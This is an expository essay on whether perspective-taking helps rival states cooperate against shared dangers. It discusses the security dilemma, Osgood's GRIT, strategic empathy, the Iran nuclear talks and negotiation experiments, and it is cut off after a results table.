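# Perspective-taking and cooperation between adversaries on shared global risks

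## What perspective-taking is, and why rivals misread each other

Perspective-taking is the attempt to work out how a situation looks to someone else, including what that person wants and fears. Governments have to do this with their rivals, and they often get it wrong. In the early 2000s, the administration of George W. Bush wanted to deploy missile defences. It argued that they would protect the United States from a limited missile attack by a country such as Iran or North Korea. Booth and Wheeler (2008) explain in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that strategic planners in Russia and China saw such plans differently. The planners considered the shield together with the nuclear missiles that the United States already had. A country that could destroy most of its enemy's missiles in a first strike, and then shoot down the few that survived, might one day be tempted to try, so they saw the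 shield as part of an attack. The American explanation may have been sincere, but the hardware would have looked the same if it were not.

These rivals also share dangers, most obviously nuclear war. Scholars disagree about whether rivals facing a common danger cooperate more when each understands how the other sees its own interests. Some think they do, because much of the hostility comes from fear, which understanding can relieve. Others see understanding a rival as mainly a tool of competition, which helps a government outmanoeuvre an opponent at least as often as reassure one. A third view is that understanding matters much less than incentives and enforceable commitments.

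### What "empathy" can mean

Arguments about empathy between enemies are easily confused because the word has several meanings. Suppose an American official is preparing for missile defence talks with a Russian general. If she works out that he fears a disarming first strike, and why, she is using cognitive empathy. She understands his view, but need not share his feelings or approve of his aims. If she feels some of his dread herself, that is affective empathy. If she is concerned for his welfare, and so is sorry he is afraid and wants him to be less so, that is sympathy. She can have cognitive empathy without the other two, and would need it just as much to keep the general frightened as to calm him down.

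She may also be wrong about him. Perspective-seeking means finding out another's view by asking, listening or gathering evidence, whereas perspective-taking may involve only imagination. The official could ask the general, or read what Russian officers write for one another. She could also consult people who have taken part in unofficial dialogue, often called Track 2, in which scientists, former officials and other private individuals from rival states talk to each other. Abbe (2026) stresses this difference in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College. Abbe thinks perspective-taking can backfire in a competitive setting, and wants security officials to look systematically for information that would test their assumptions.

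Neuroscientists often describe empathy as automatic, like flinching at another person's pain. Some scholars of diplomacy have concluded that leaders can read each other's intentions when they meet face to face. Baker (2019), in *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation*, doubts that either process helps much with hostile governments. Their officials may rarely meet, so they have to build an understanding of the other side at a distance and over time, which takes deliberate effort. This effort is usually called strategic empathy when its purpose is to predict or influence what a foreign government does.

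### The security dilemma

Even if everyone at the missile talks were sincere and nobody wanted a war, the shield could still make relations worse because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis did more than anyone to develop the idea, and *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) describes the mechanism roughly as follows. No authority above governments can enforce agreements between them. A government therefore cannot count on a neighbour's goodwill to last, or give a believable guarantee of its own future conduct, so it arms. But forces that can protect a country can usually threaten its neighbour too. The neighbour's leaders see those forces, acquire arms and allies of their own, and come to regard the first country as hostile. The first government,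 convinced that its own purposes were defensive, sees this response as proof of the neighbour's ill will.

People see much more easily how a rival's arms threaten them than how their own arms threaten the rival. Before the First World War, Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain. He thought Germany ran no such risk from British superiority, since "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, judges this half correct. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but the British fleet could seize Germany's colonies and overseas trade in any quarrel, whatever the British intended.

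John Herz and the historian Herbert Butterfield both arrived at the idea of the security dilemma around 1950, but they explained it differently. Herz, who coined the term, thought that fear came from the structure of the situation, because groups with no protector above them must "kill or perish". Butterfield blamed a failure of imagination. People know that their own intentions are peaceful, so they cannot grasp that anyone might reasonably fear them. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield held out no hope that statesmen would ever overcome this. Herz became more hopeful. In a 1959 passage that Baker quotes, he reasoned that if the inability to imagine the other side's fear had done so much to worsen the dilemma, explaining this to people might enable them to imagine that fear.

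However, a leader who realises that a rival may be afraid still does not know whether he is. Booth and Wheeler therefore divide the security dilemma into two. Leaders first face a dilemma of interpretation, in which they must judge whether the other side is preparing to defend itself or to attack. They then face a dilemma of response, in which they must choose whether to deter or to reassure. Misplaced suspicion can start a contest that neither side wanted, while misplaced trust leaves a country open to coercion. Booth and Wheeler think that governments can never fully escape this uncertainty, because so many weapons serve for both defence and attack and because nobody can fully know what another person is thinking.

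### Spiral or deterrence?

Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, set out two models of how leaders misjudge their rivals. In the spiral model, two frightened states provoke each other although neither wants to attack. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state attacks because its opponent looks weak. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a government brings on war through a policy that it wrongly expects to make the other side comply. That policy is a threat in the spiral model and a concession in the deterrence model.

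The same behaviour can therefore call for opposite responses, depending on the motive behind it. If a rival doubles its missile force because its leaders are frightened, the right policy is reassurance, meaning actions that show that one does not intend to exploit or attack them. If they are looking for an opportunity, the right policy is firmness. Choosing the wrong policy does harm, since threats confirm the fears of a frightened government and concessions encourage an ambitious one. The British government faced this choice with the new Nazi regime in the mid-1930s. North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950 also seems to fit the deterrence model fairly well, since Jervis writes that Stalin authorised it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist.

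The two cases are hard to tell apart by watching what the rival does, because the same hostile act can come from fear or from ambition. Even historians with access to archives have trouble, because the answer can depend on how far back they trace the motive. Jervis's example is the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. At first glance, they look like a product of mutual insecurity. Later research suggests that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted them to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which sounds offensive. But Jervis thinks Khrushchev cared so much about West Berlin largely because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and shore up the East German government, and those aims look defensive again.

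Not every spiral rests on a mistake. A second set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception feeds, and treats those that grow out of real competition for security separately. The distinction matters for perspective-taking because two governments that each feel safe only with the larger army may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to agree.

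### Biases towards the hostile reading

Uncertainty alone would produce errors in both directions. Psychologists have described several habits of mind that could push leaders towards suspicion in particular.

The best-known reason rivals misread each other is the attribution error, in which people attribute a rival's hostile acts to its character and their own to circumstances. *The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) gives the Cold War example of an American who explains Soviet weapons by evil intentions and neglects the possibility that the Soviets needed them for security. The error may be stronger in some places than in others. According to Abbe, Americans tend to rely on simple explanations from character when a motive is unclear, whereas East Asian observers consider a broader range of causes. Yet she also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans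 see China, so considering more causes has evidently not led to a kinder view of the rival.

When both sides make such errors at once, they can form mirror images of each other. The phrase comes from Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American social psychologist who spoke some Russian and who published his impressions of a visit to the Soviet Union in 1961. He found that the Russians' distorted picture of America was "curiously similar" to the American picture of them. Each side saw the other's actions as hostile and aggressive, and Bronfenbrenner warned that such beliefs could be self-fulfilling. He was reporting impressions rather than measurements, and the similarity of the two accusations does not show that both are false. Jervis notes that historians of the Cold War have also produced mirror images. The orthodox school blames an expansionist Soviet Union, and the revisionist school tells much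 the same story with the roles reversed, but one of them might be largely right. The Carnegie Endowment's *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015) also found, in survey data from the United States and China, that people who thought their own nation exceptional did not necessarily denigrate the other one.

A third bias, reactive devaluation, affects negotiation directly. People value an offer less because a rival made it. American officials would show this bias if they had privately drafted a limit on missile interceptors, then liked it less once Russian diplomats proposed the same limit. Some discount is reasonable, since a rival will presumably propose what suits it and may know something the other side does not. But an arrangement that suits one side may suit the other too. Abbe observes that Western negotiators tend to assume a fixed pie, in which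 one party's gain is the other's loss. On that assumption, the rival's approval alone would count against a proposal. The security dilemma adds a further reason for distrust, because a frightened government has grounds to suspect that a friendly gesture is a trick to make it lower its guard.

### Power and perceived threat

Pomeroy accepts that power brings material advantages but finds that the feeling of power makes people see more threat. Jervis had given a reason in 1978 to expect the stronger side to be calmer, which is that a state that can survive a rival's cheating need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. After the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent because it was an island with stable politics, while Austria could not because it had strong powers all around it.

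His first experiment, in July 2021, involved 880 adults in Beijing. Each imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All were told there was a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour would eventually use its nuclear weapons to attack. Participants were then randomly told either that their country was much more powerful than the neighbour and a strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the nuclear programme, or that the two were similar in power and a strike had a 10 per cent chance. Participants assigned the more powerful country rated the neighbour as more of a threat (a regression coefficient of 0.25, on a ten-point scale) and gave more support to a strike (0.26). The effect was larger among people who already believed that other countries often harboured aggressive intentions towards China.

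In May 2024 Pomeroy ran an extended version with 1,434 adults in the United States and added a third group, whose country was much weaker than the neighbour and had only a 5 per cent chance of a successful strike. Compared with that group, participants whose country was powerful agreed more strongly, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, that the neighbour probably had aggressive intentions. They also found the matter more urgent and felt more confident in their judgement. Pomeroy argues that power encourages people to rely on gut feeling and prior belief, while the weak have to pay attention to others. In a further experiment he put some Americans under time pressure, which also encourages intuition, and they were more likely to see China as a serious threat.

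In the American experiment, support for a strike rose far more (1.21 on a ten-point scale) than perceived threat did, which is unsurprising because the chance of success went from 5 to 90 per cent. The ratings of hostile intent are more informative, because a better chance of winning is no evidence about what the neighbour wants. Even so, the effects on perceived threat are modest, and the participants were ordinary adults imagining that they ran a country. Pomeroy finds the same pattern in a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, where those with a greater sense of Russian power also saw more threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. That is a correlation, and it could have other causes. An earlier experiment by other researchers, which he cites, found that the stronger side perceived less military threat. If Pomeroy is right, though, the result is a problem for great powers,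 because their leaders would be the least inclined to consider how things look from the other side.

### Why a common danger is not enough

A shared global risk is a danger, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or loss of control over AI, that would harm both sides of a rivalry. The harm need not be equal, and the rivals may disagree about how likely it is, but neither can count on escaping harm while the other suffers. However, a government that takes precautions, such as halting a weapons programme or opening its laboratories to foreign inspectors, gives something up immediately, and its rival may benefit.

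Whether rivals cooperate depends heavily on what each would do if it could trust the other. In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint to racing if it expects the other to show restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

Cooperation can fail even in the assurance game, which looks like the easier of the two. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Every hunter prefers the stag to a rabbit, but any of them may still chase a rabbit because he fears that another hunter has not understood the plan, cannot resist temptation, or distrusts a third. If he voices this fear, he gives the others a reason to suspect him.

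Planners sometimes do not consider restraint. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line to Seistan, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility of neither building.

Rivals still face the commitment problem, which is that a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise it may later gain by breaking. Verification, which uses inspections or technical means to check whether a party is keeping an agreement, cannot show what the next government will do. Leaders change their minds and lose office, and, as Jervis points out, even those who favor the status quo cannot bind their successors. So a government might correctly see that its rival's present leaders are frightened and want no war, and still have a reason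 to arm.

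## The view that understanding a rival lowers hostility

Ralph White, an American psychologist who wrote about US-Soviet relations, called empathy "the great corrective" for the misperceptions that lead to war. He used the word to mean a realistic understanding of an opponent's thoughts and feelings. Consistent Life Network's *Using Empathy during a New Cold War* reprints a passage in which he insists that this is possible "even when a conflict is so intense that sympathy is out of the question". White and those who share his view think that understanding can relieve the part of the hostility that comes from fear, but not that it settles every quarrel.

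White applied the idea to the Soviet Union in his 1984 book *Fearful Warriors*. According to a review by Miceli (1985), he used "chessplayer's empathy", his term for working out what a calculating opponent would gain or lose from each possible move. On that analysis, the Soviet actions that the West feared most, such as a nuclear first strike or an invasion of Western Europe, looked highly unlikely. In *Misperception and War*, White (2004) examined ten conflicts of the previous century and concluded that empathy could be an effective antidote to misperception. Because he chose conflicts in which misperception had caused trouble, these cases can show that leaders often misread each other, but not how often a better reading would have prevented a war.

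Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for seven years in the 1960s, came to a similar view through experience. Errol Morris's film *The Fog of War* arranges its interviews with McNamara as eleven lessons, the first of which is "Empathize with your enemy". McNamara's example is the Cuban missile crisis, when a former ambassador to Moscow correctly predicted that Khrushchev would accept a deal that let him claim to have saved Cuba. The ambassador had stayed with Khrushchev and knew him well, so he was not relying on imagination alone. McNamara contrasts this with Vietnam. *The day empathy saved the world* (Krznaric, 2010) quotes him as saying that "we didn't know them well enough to empathize", and that Americans therefore saw the war as part of the Cold War, while the Vietnamese saw it as a civil war. McNamara also said "we lucked out" in the missile crisis, and he did not think empathy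 was enough to keep anyone safe.

Booth and Wheeler named the skill security dilemma sensibility. A leader who has it can see that a rival's military policy may have several motives, including fear, and is ready to respond to that. The leader also sees "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". Van Jackson, in *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, turns this into questions for officials. Before announcing a new base, tariff or arms sale, they should ask how it makes their country more secure and how it will affect the rival's view of their intentions. When the rival does something unwelcome, they should ask how far the rival is responding to their own actions. Jackson tried to work this way in the Pentagon under Barack Obama and later as a public critic. He reports that government policies did not reflect his advice, except in the North Korean nuclear crisis of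 2017.

### From noticing fear to relieving it

Understanding a rival lowers hostility only if several things happen in order. Suppose an American president is about to approve more missile interceptors while Russia is building more missiles. The president realizes that the Russians may be acting from fear, and then that the American interceptors are part of what frightens them. He offers reassurance, perhaps by capping the number of interceptors and letting Russian officers inspect the sites. The Russian leaders take the offer as he meant it and respond with some restraint of their own.

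Recognizing a rival's fear helps only if the rival is in fact afraid, and it takes a president who is inclined to look for that fear. Baker thinks leaders differ a good deal in this inclination and seldom become more empathic in office. He allows that a shock can change them, as the Soviet war scare of 1983 moved Ronald Reagan to seek ways of reassuring Moscow, and that so can repeated meetings in which opponents come to see each other as human beings. If he is right, whether understanding a rival lowers hostility depends heavily on who is in power.

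A leader can more easily recognize that a rival is afraid than see his own side's part in causing that fear. Baker distinguishes between knowing that Iranian leaders feel disrespected by the United States and asking why they do, since the answer may involve US actions. Similarly, a US president would have to accept that missile interceptors he regards as purely defensive could alarm a reasonable Russian. A leader's advisers may also have spent their careers assuming bad faith on the other side.

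A leader might understand that the Russians are frightened and still offer nothing. He also has to want them less frightened, and he needs an offer that his own government will support and that does not leave the country exposed. Baker complains that Booth and Wheeler say little about how a leader gets from understanding to action. Baker argues that empathy changes what leaders take their interests to be. Once they see why a demand is intolerable to the other side, they may find they can do without it, which would widen the range of deals both sides could accept.

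The Russians then have to read the offer correctly, though they have biases of their own and good reason to suspect a trick. Baker treats communication as part of empathy, because an empathic leader works out how a message will sound to the other side and words it accordingly. Other scholars had written that Bill Clinton was an empathic person who failed to express his empathy at the Camp David summit of 2000. To Baker, failing to express empathy is a failure of empathy. This is good advice for diplomats, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if every failed gesture shows that the sender lacked empathy, none can count as evidence against the claim that empathy works.

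Finally, the Russian leaders must prefer mutual restraint to an advantage over a more relaxed United States, and they must be able to persuade their own generals. They would have that preference in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they could understand the offer and still take the benefit without restraining themselves.

A sequence like this can easily fail even when each step is likely. If each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance (an invented figure) of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole sequence would succeed about one time in six. But a government can try more than once, and either side can start.

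### The Iran nuclear talks

Baker illustrates his theory with relations between the United States and Iran from 2009 to 2016. He interviewed 13 former Obama administration officials. He calls the study a "plausibility probe", meaning that it is intended to show that the theory is worth pursuing rather than to prove it.

Obama first tried to reassure Iran in 2009. He wrote privately to its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, that the United States was not trying to subvert his government, and in a public message for the Persian New Year he called the country by its full name, the Islamic Republic of Iran. Neither gesture overcame the mistrust, and the administration soon sought further sanctions, which may have undone whatever good the gestures did.

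A change of position on uranium enrichment had more effect. Enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs, and the Bush administration had insisted that Iran suspend all of it before serious talks began. Obama's officials gradually concluded that no Iranian leader could agree to this, because Iranians regarded enrichment as a national achievement, which Iran's senior negotiator compared to a moon shot. In March 2013, at a secret meeting in Oman, the American diplomat William Burns told the Iranians that the United States would consider a limited enrichment programme as part of a full agreement. He later wrote that there would have been no deal without this. The negotiators also left Iran's missiles out of the agreement. One of them told Baker that sanctions had kept Iran from buying good military aircraft, so it had come to depend on missiles for defence. The two sides and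 five other powers concluded the deal in July 2015.

Baker calls empathy a necessary condition for easing this kind of conflict, but a single case could not establish that. Most accounts of the Iran nuclear deal credit the sanctions, and Baker accepts that they helped bring it about. Finding out the least a rival will accept is also an ordinary bargaining skill, and a negotiator who cared nothing for Iranian fears could have worked out that a demand for zero enrichment would fail. Baker also spoke only to Americans. They may flatter themselves, but they are good witnesses to what American officials thought and why they changed their position. They cannot say much about how Khamenei read the offer.

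What happened after the deal points to a further weakness. Officials who carried it out were in almost daily contact with their Iranian counterparts, and some began to describe the relationship as trusting. Donald Trump took office in 2017 and withdrew from the agreement in 2018. In Baker's view, only a few senior people had come to understand Iran, and their understanding had not yet become part of how the bureaucracy worked.

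### Osgood's plan for an arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, worked out the most detailed procedure for reassuring a rival. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a student meeting that each superpower responded to the other's moves both militarily and psychologically. This was his starting point, and he found it hopeful, because a side so ready to respond to threats might also respond to conciliation.

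He called the plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT, and published it as a book in 1962. One side starts by making small concessions without waiting for an agreement. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces his six rules, which come to this:

1. Take greater risks only as the opponent reciprocates.
2. Vary the concessions, using science, trade and culture as well as arms, and different parts of the world.
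3. Do not let the opponent predict what the next concession will be, or where and when it will come.
4. Mean it. A government that is only manoeuvring will soon be found out by allies and enemies alike.
5. Announce each concession publicly before carrying it out, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invite the opponent to respond in some way.
6. Keep going for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once or trouble breaks out elsewhere.

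Most of the rules address a way reassurance can fail. Announcing the gesture publicly makes it harder to misread and lets outsiders check whether the government kept its word. Persistence matters because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first concession as a trick. Tying risk to reciprocation limits the damage if the rival turns out to be ambitious rather than afraid. The first and last rules seem to conflict, since one makes concessions depend on the rival's response and the other tells a government to continue without one. A government can follow both by making small concessions while the rival is silent and saving the large ones until it responds.

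A deeper problem is how large the concessions should be. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), explains that each had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something had really changed. These requirements conflict because a concession that risks little is easy to make even for a dishonest government, so the rival has no strong reason to believe it.

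The standard example is John F. Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963, in which he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later, and within ten days of the speech negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the governments. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests while the two sides negotiated the treaty that banned them. Bunn adds that both sides later made reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, in the production of nuclear material for weapons and in troops in Central Europe.

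By the autumn the exchange was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode at the time, thought its success had made Washington uncomfortable. The Soviet Union had begun to offer its own concessions, which the United States had to match or be blamed for ending the thaw. West Germany objected, and an election year was coming. If Etzioni was right, the Soviet Union understood the signals well enough, and the process stalled because the United States, which had started it, did not want to go further.

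The episode fits Osgood's pattern, but probably no one was following his plan. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Kennedy's papers list the book, in one entry as a copy sent by a man in Ann Arbor, so it reached the White House, but the president may not have read it. The missile crisis eight months earlier could also explain the thaw, since both leaders may have been looking for a way to calm things down whatever the other did. Neither side gave up much that it could not take back, because the treaty still allowed underground testing.

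According to Bidgood, Wheeler has objected that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaved well over small matters will do so over large ones. Each successful round raises the stakes and the temptation to cheat, so a patient deceiver could match the early concessions and defect later, when it had more to gain. Osgood seems to have taken this worry seriously, since by 1980 he had expanded his rules to ten, with far more about protecting the side that moves first.

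### Wright's case and his remedies

GRIT depends on a government being willing to start. Robert Wright, an American journalist who writes about evolution and history, has focused on why governments so rarely are. He makes his case in *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

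Wright observes that with many global dangers, including climate change, engineered pandemics and several kinds of arms race, every country could gain by holding back if the others did too. He thinks the solutions will be intrusive. A treaty that could stop any laboratory in the world from making a biological weapon would need inspectors or monitoring equipment everywhere, including in the United States. Countries will not accept this while they are so suspicious of one another, and a country as divided as the United States could hardly agree to anything ambitious. He concludes that people have to address the psychology behind the suspicion as well as the policies.

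Wright thinks the worst parts of this psychology are subtle and feel like reasoning. He emphasises the attribution error, and adds that people explain away an enemy's good behaviour as a pose. If he is right, a rival will tend to dismiss gestures meant to reassure it. In *The God Test*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith about Wright's 2026 book of the same name, Wright said that once people have cast someone as the enemy, that person can hardly escape the label. The book argues that governing AI will take "a modest moral upgrade", by which he means that people must get better at seeing things objectively.

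Wright's remedies are mostly habits for individuals. Mindfulness meditation, he says, helps people notice how their feelings influence their thoughts, so they may pause before reposting something that merely flatters their own side. They can also look for the circumstances behind an opponent's conduct, as a parent might wonder whether a daughter who was mean on the playground had missed her nap. In the conversation with Goldsmith he adds "organic transparency", which depends less on willpower. When two countries trade with each other and their scientists have drinks together after conferences, each learns more about what the other is doing, which is closer to perspective-seeking than to perspective-taking.

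Wright gives little evidence that any of this works. He reports that on the video debate website he ran, bloggers who had been rude about each other in print became civil once they were talking. He also says that bringing together people from hostile communities, such as Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, does not help by itself, and that they need a goal they can reach only together. That seems sensible, but it supports changing people's incentives at least as much as improving their understanding. When Wiblin asked about research on reducing the attribution error, Wright replied that he was "not that well-versed" in such exercises and wondered whether listeners knew of successful techniques. He also concedes that mindfulness is "a neutral tool" that people could use for bad ends.

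Wiblin objected that people have been preaching these virtues for as long as there have been written records. Wright answered that the chance of success may be low, but the stakes are high enough to make the attempt worthwhile. That argument justifies some effort, but it applies equally to any other long shot against the same dangers. Goldsmith asked whose minds would have to change, and whether Wright meant Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Wright said it would probably take something more like a grassroots movement, because some politicians will always benefit from making people fear foreigners. He hopes that a near miss with AI might speed this up. Goldsmith said the book had left him more pessimistic, because there was so little time for a change on that scale.

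### Does empathy excuse aggression?

People who recommend understanding an enemy are often accused of making excuses for him. Wright complains that anyone who tries to see how things look to the governments of Russia, China, Iran or North Korea gets called an apologist. They usually reply that understanding is not agreement. John Kerry, Obama's second Secretary of State, said of the Iran talks that trying to understand adversaries "is not a favour we do for them". McNamara recommended understanding people he had no wish to placate. In a list of his lessons reprinted by the Choices Program, which produces teaching materials, he calls for empathy with terrorists, in the sense of understanding them, in order to counter their attacks.

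Anatol Lieven, writing in Responsible Statecraft (2020), rebuts the objection that understanding a rival means excusing it. He points out that George Kennan, the American diplomat, understood Stalinism deeply and was absolutely hostile to it as a result. But the example also narrows the view Lieven is defending, because it shows that understanding does not always lower hostility. Understanding lowers hostility when the rival is less dangerous than it had seemed, and may raise it when the rival is worse.

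The charge also has a practical version, that leaders who go looking for fear in a rival will find it and make concessions to an aggressor. Speaking to 80,000 Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Wright mentioned a recent build-up of Russian troops on the border. He thought it was apparently a warning in response to Ukrainian troop movements, and noted that the Russians had then withdrawn. "It doesn't justify it," he said. "It's just good to know." He may have been right about that build-up, but an official who learned from it to treat Russian deployments as signals would have been badly prepared for the one that preceded the invasion.

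White would presumably answer that this was not realistic empathy, since a realistic understanding of Vladimir Putin would have included his ambitions. That is fair as a matter of definition, but a leader deciding what to do cannot tell a correct understanding from a mistaken one that feels just as convincing.

GRIT limits what a government can lose by misjudging its rival, but only if the government has small, reversible concessions to make. In June 2022 an article in Common Dreams (2022) proposed GRIT as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine. Osgood designed the plan for two superpowers that were not fighting each other, and either could suspend a programme and restart it later. A country under invasion has few comparable options, because it may never recover territory it gives up. If Ukraine's allies made the concession instead, for example by withholding weapons, Ukraine would still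 bear most of the risk.

Lieven argues that empathy also helps a government distinguish the vital interests a rival will defend almost to the limit from its secondary ones. Knowing the difference can keep the government from blundering into a war, but it also shows where the government can push without much risk. Krznaric reads McNamara's lesson in much the same way, concluding that McNamara saw empathy as a strategic weapon, one of the means of beating the Russians.

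## The view that understanding a rival is mainly a tool of competition

Many strategists value empathy as a tool of competition. They want to understand an adversary accurately so that they can predict what it will do, deter it or drive a better bargain with it. They would also welcome a less hostile relationship, but that is not their reason for seeking this understanding.

H. R. McMaster, a retired American general and former national security adviser, is one of the best-known advocates of this view. Vowell and Evans (2022) quote his definition of strategic empathy as "the skill of understanding what drives and constrains one's adversary". McMaster offers it as the cure for what he calls strategic narcissism. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, explains that strategic narcissists see a problem as they wish it were, and consider other countries only in relation to their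 own. After the Cold War, for example, Americans assumed that military competition was finished, while China increased its defence spending by over 800 per cent between 1992 and 2018. McMaster wants officials to see such problems from the rival's side in order to serve American aims. The Hoover Institution's *H. R. McMaster Advises on How to Overcome Strategic Narcissism* (2021) presents his advice as a way to make foreign policy more effective and advance American influence.

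Allison Abbe, a psychologist at the War College, thinks that even the word "empathy" implies too much concern for an adversary. In *Understanding the Adversary* (2023), she explains that psychologists have studied empathy mostly in helping relationships, such as between a clinician and a patient. A clinician wants the patient to get better, but an intelligence analyst need not wish a hostile general well. Abbe therefore recommends perspective-taking alone, which she says lets officials understand an adversary while maintaining their own interests.

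### Shore's pattern breaks

McMaster took the idea of strategic empathy from the historian Zachary Shore, whose book *A Sense of the Enemy* also proposes a method for it. Shore wants to identify a rival's underlying drivers, which are the reasons for its goals, and its underlying constraints, which keep it from doing all that it could. He thinks that a rival's routine behaviour is a poor guide to either. A government that holds military exercises near a border every summer may do so from fear, ambition or habit, and repeated exercises will not show which. Shore looks instead at pattern breaks, when a shock upsets the routine and forces leaders to respond. They may then have to give up one thing they value to protect another, and an observer can see which they keep.

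In *Strategic Empathy*, Bidgood, Carlin and colleagues (2023) applied this method to eight pattern breaks involving the strategic weapons of Russia, North Korea and Iran. They count both surprising acts by the adversary and events that happen to it as pattern breaks. The analyst first establishes the old pattern, to have something to compare the break with, and then asks what the government did differently and which drivers and constraints would explain it. The researchers advise checking the answer against other breaks involving the same country, and against as many kinds of source as possible, including mediators, unofficial dialogue and former officials.

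Russia's behaviour in Ukraine shows how such an inference works and how it can fail. *Strategic Empathy* (The Diplomat, 2016) identified the old pattern as Ukraine's balancing act between Russia and the West, and the break as the Maidan protests of 2013, which threatened to move the country fully into the Western camp. Vladimir Putin responded with military force, but covertly and short of all-out war. The article inferred that Putin regarded influence in Ukraine as crucial (the driver) and would apply just enough pressure to preserve it (the constraint). It dismissed those who compared him to Hitler as alarmists.

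In February 2022 Putin launched a full-scale invasion. The inference about what drove him looks sound in retrospect, but the inference about what constrained him was badly wrong. His restraint in 2014 showed what he was willing to do at that time, given the consequences he then expected, but not whether he had limited aims or was waiting for a better opportunity. Bidgood and colleagues warn against assuming that an adversary has a fixed nature and will keep behaving as it did before. That is good advice, but the method is useful for prediction only if something about the adversary stays the same, and the analyst has to judge what.

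Hindsight also makes the method look easier than it is, because a historian already knows which shocks mattered. Bidgood and colleagues list making policy during a pattern break among the serious difficulties, along with having little or no direct contact with the adversary. They present strategic empathy as a complement to other kinds of analysis and do not claim it is a causal theory.

### What negotiators gain by thinking like the other side

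Researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of understanding an opponent in historical cases. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, tried to do so with American-style business negotiations. In three studies with MBA students on negotiation courses, they compared perspective-taking with empathy, by which they meant an emotional connection with the other person.

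In the first, 35 pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so no deal on price alone was possible. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. Pairs that discovered each other's needs could agree on a lower price plus a job, and 24 pairs did. A week later the students filled in a personality questionnaire, and pairs that scored higher on perspective-taking had been more likely to reach a deal. Pairs that scored higher on empathy had been, if anything, less likely to, though that result could easily have been chance.

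People who score high on perspective-taking may differ from others in many ways, so in the second study the researchers told buyers what to focus on instead of relying on their scores. Another 76 pairs played the same game. The researchers told some buyers to try to understand what the seller was thinking and what his interests were, others to try to understand what he was feeling, and a control group to concentrate on their own role. The pairs reached a deal 76 per cent of the time when the buyer thought about the seller's interests, 54 per cent when the buyer thought about his feelings, and 39 per cent in the control group. The advantage of perspective-taking over the control was statistically significant, but its advantage over empathy was not. A gap that large would appear about 9 per cent of the time even if the two instructions worked equally well. Sellers were most satisfied with their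 treatment when the buyer had thought about their feelings.

The third study measured how many points each side earned in a negotiation between a recruiter and a job candidate. They negotiated eight issues, and the best possible total for a pair was 13,200 points. Their interests were directly opposed on two issues, including salary, and the same on two others. The remaining four allowed trades. The candidate could earn up to 4,000 points from the bonus and the recruiter only 1,600, while for holidays the figures were reversed. If a halfway settlement earns half the points, settling both issues halfway gives the pair 5,600 points. Giving the candidate the full bonus and the recruiter the short holidays gives them 8,000.

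This time the recruiters received the instructions. Galinsky and colleagues report these averages for the 73 pairs:

| Recruiter's instruction | Pair's total | Recruiter | Candidate | Pairs reaching the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider your own role | 10,961 | 5,515 | 5,446 | 12% |
| Imagine how the candidate feels | 11,711 | 5,092 | 6,619 | 22% |
| Imagine what the candidate thinks | 12,150 | 6,220 | 5,930 | 40% |

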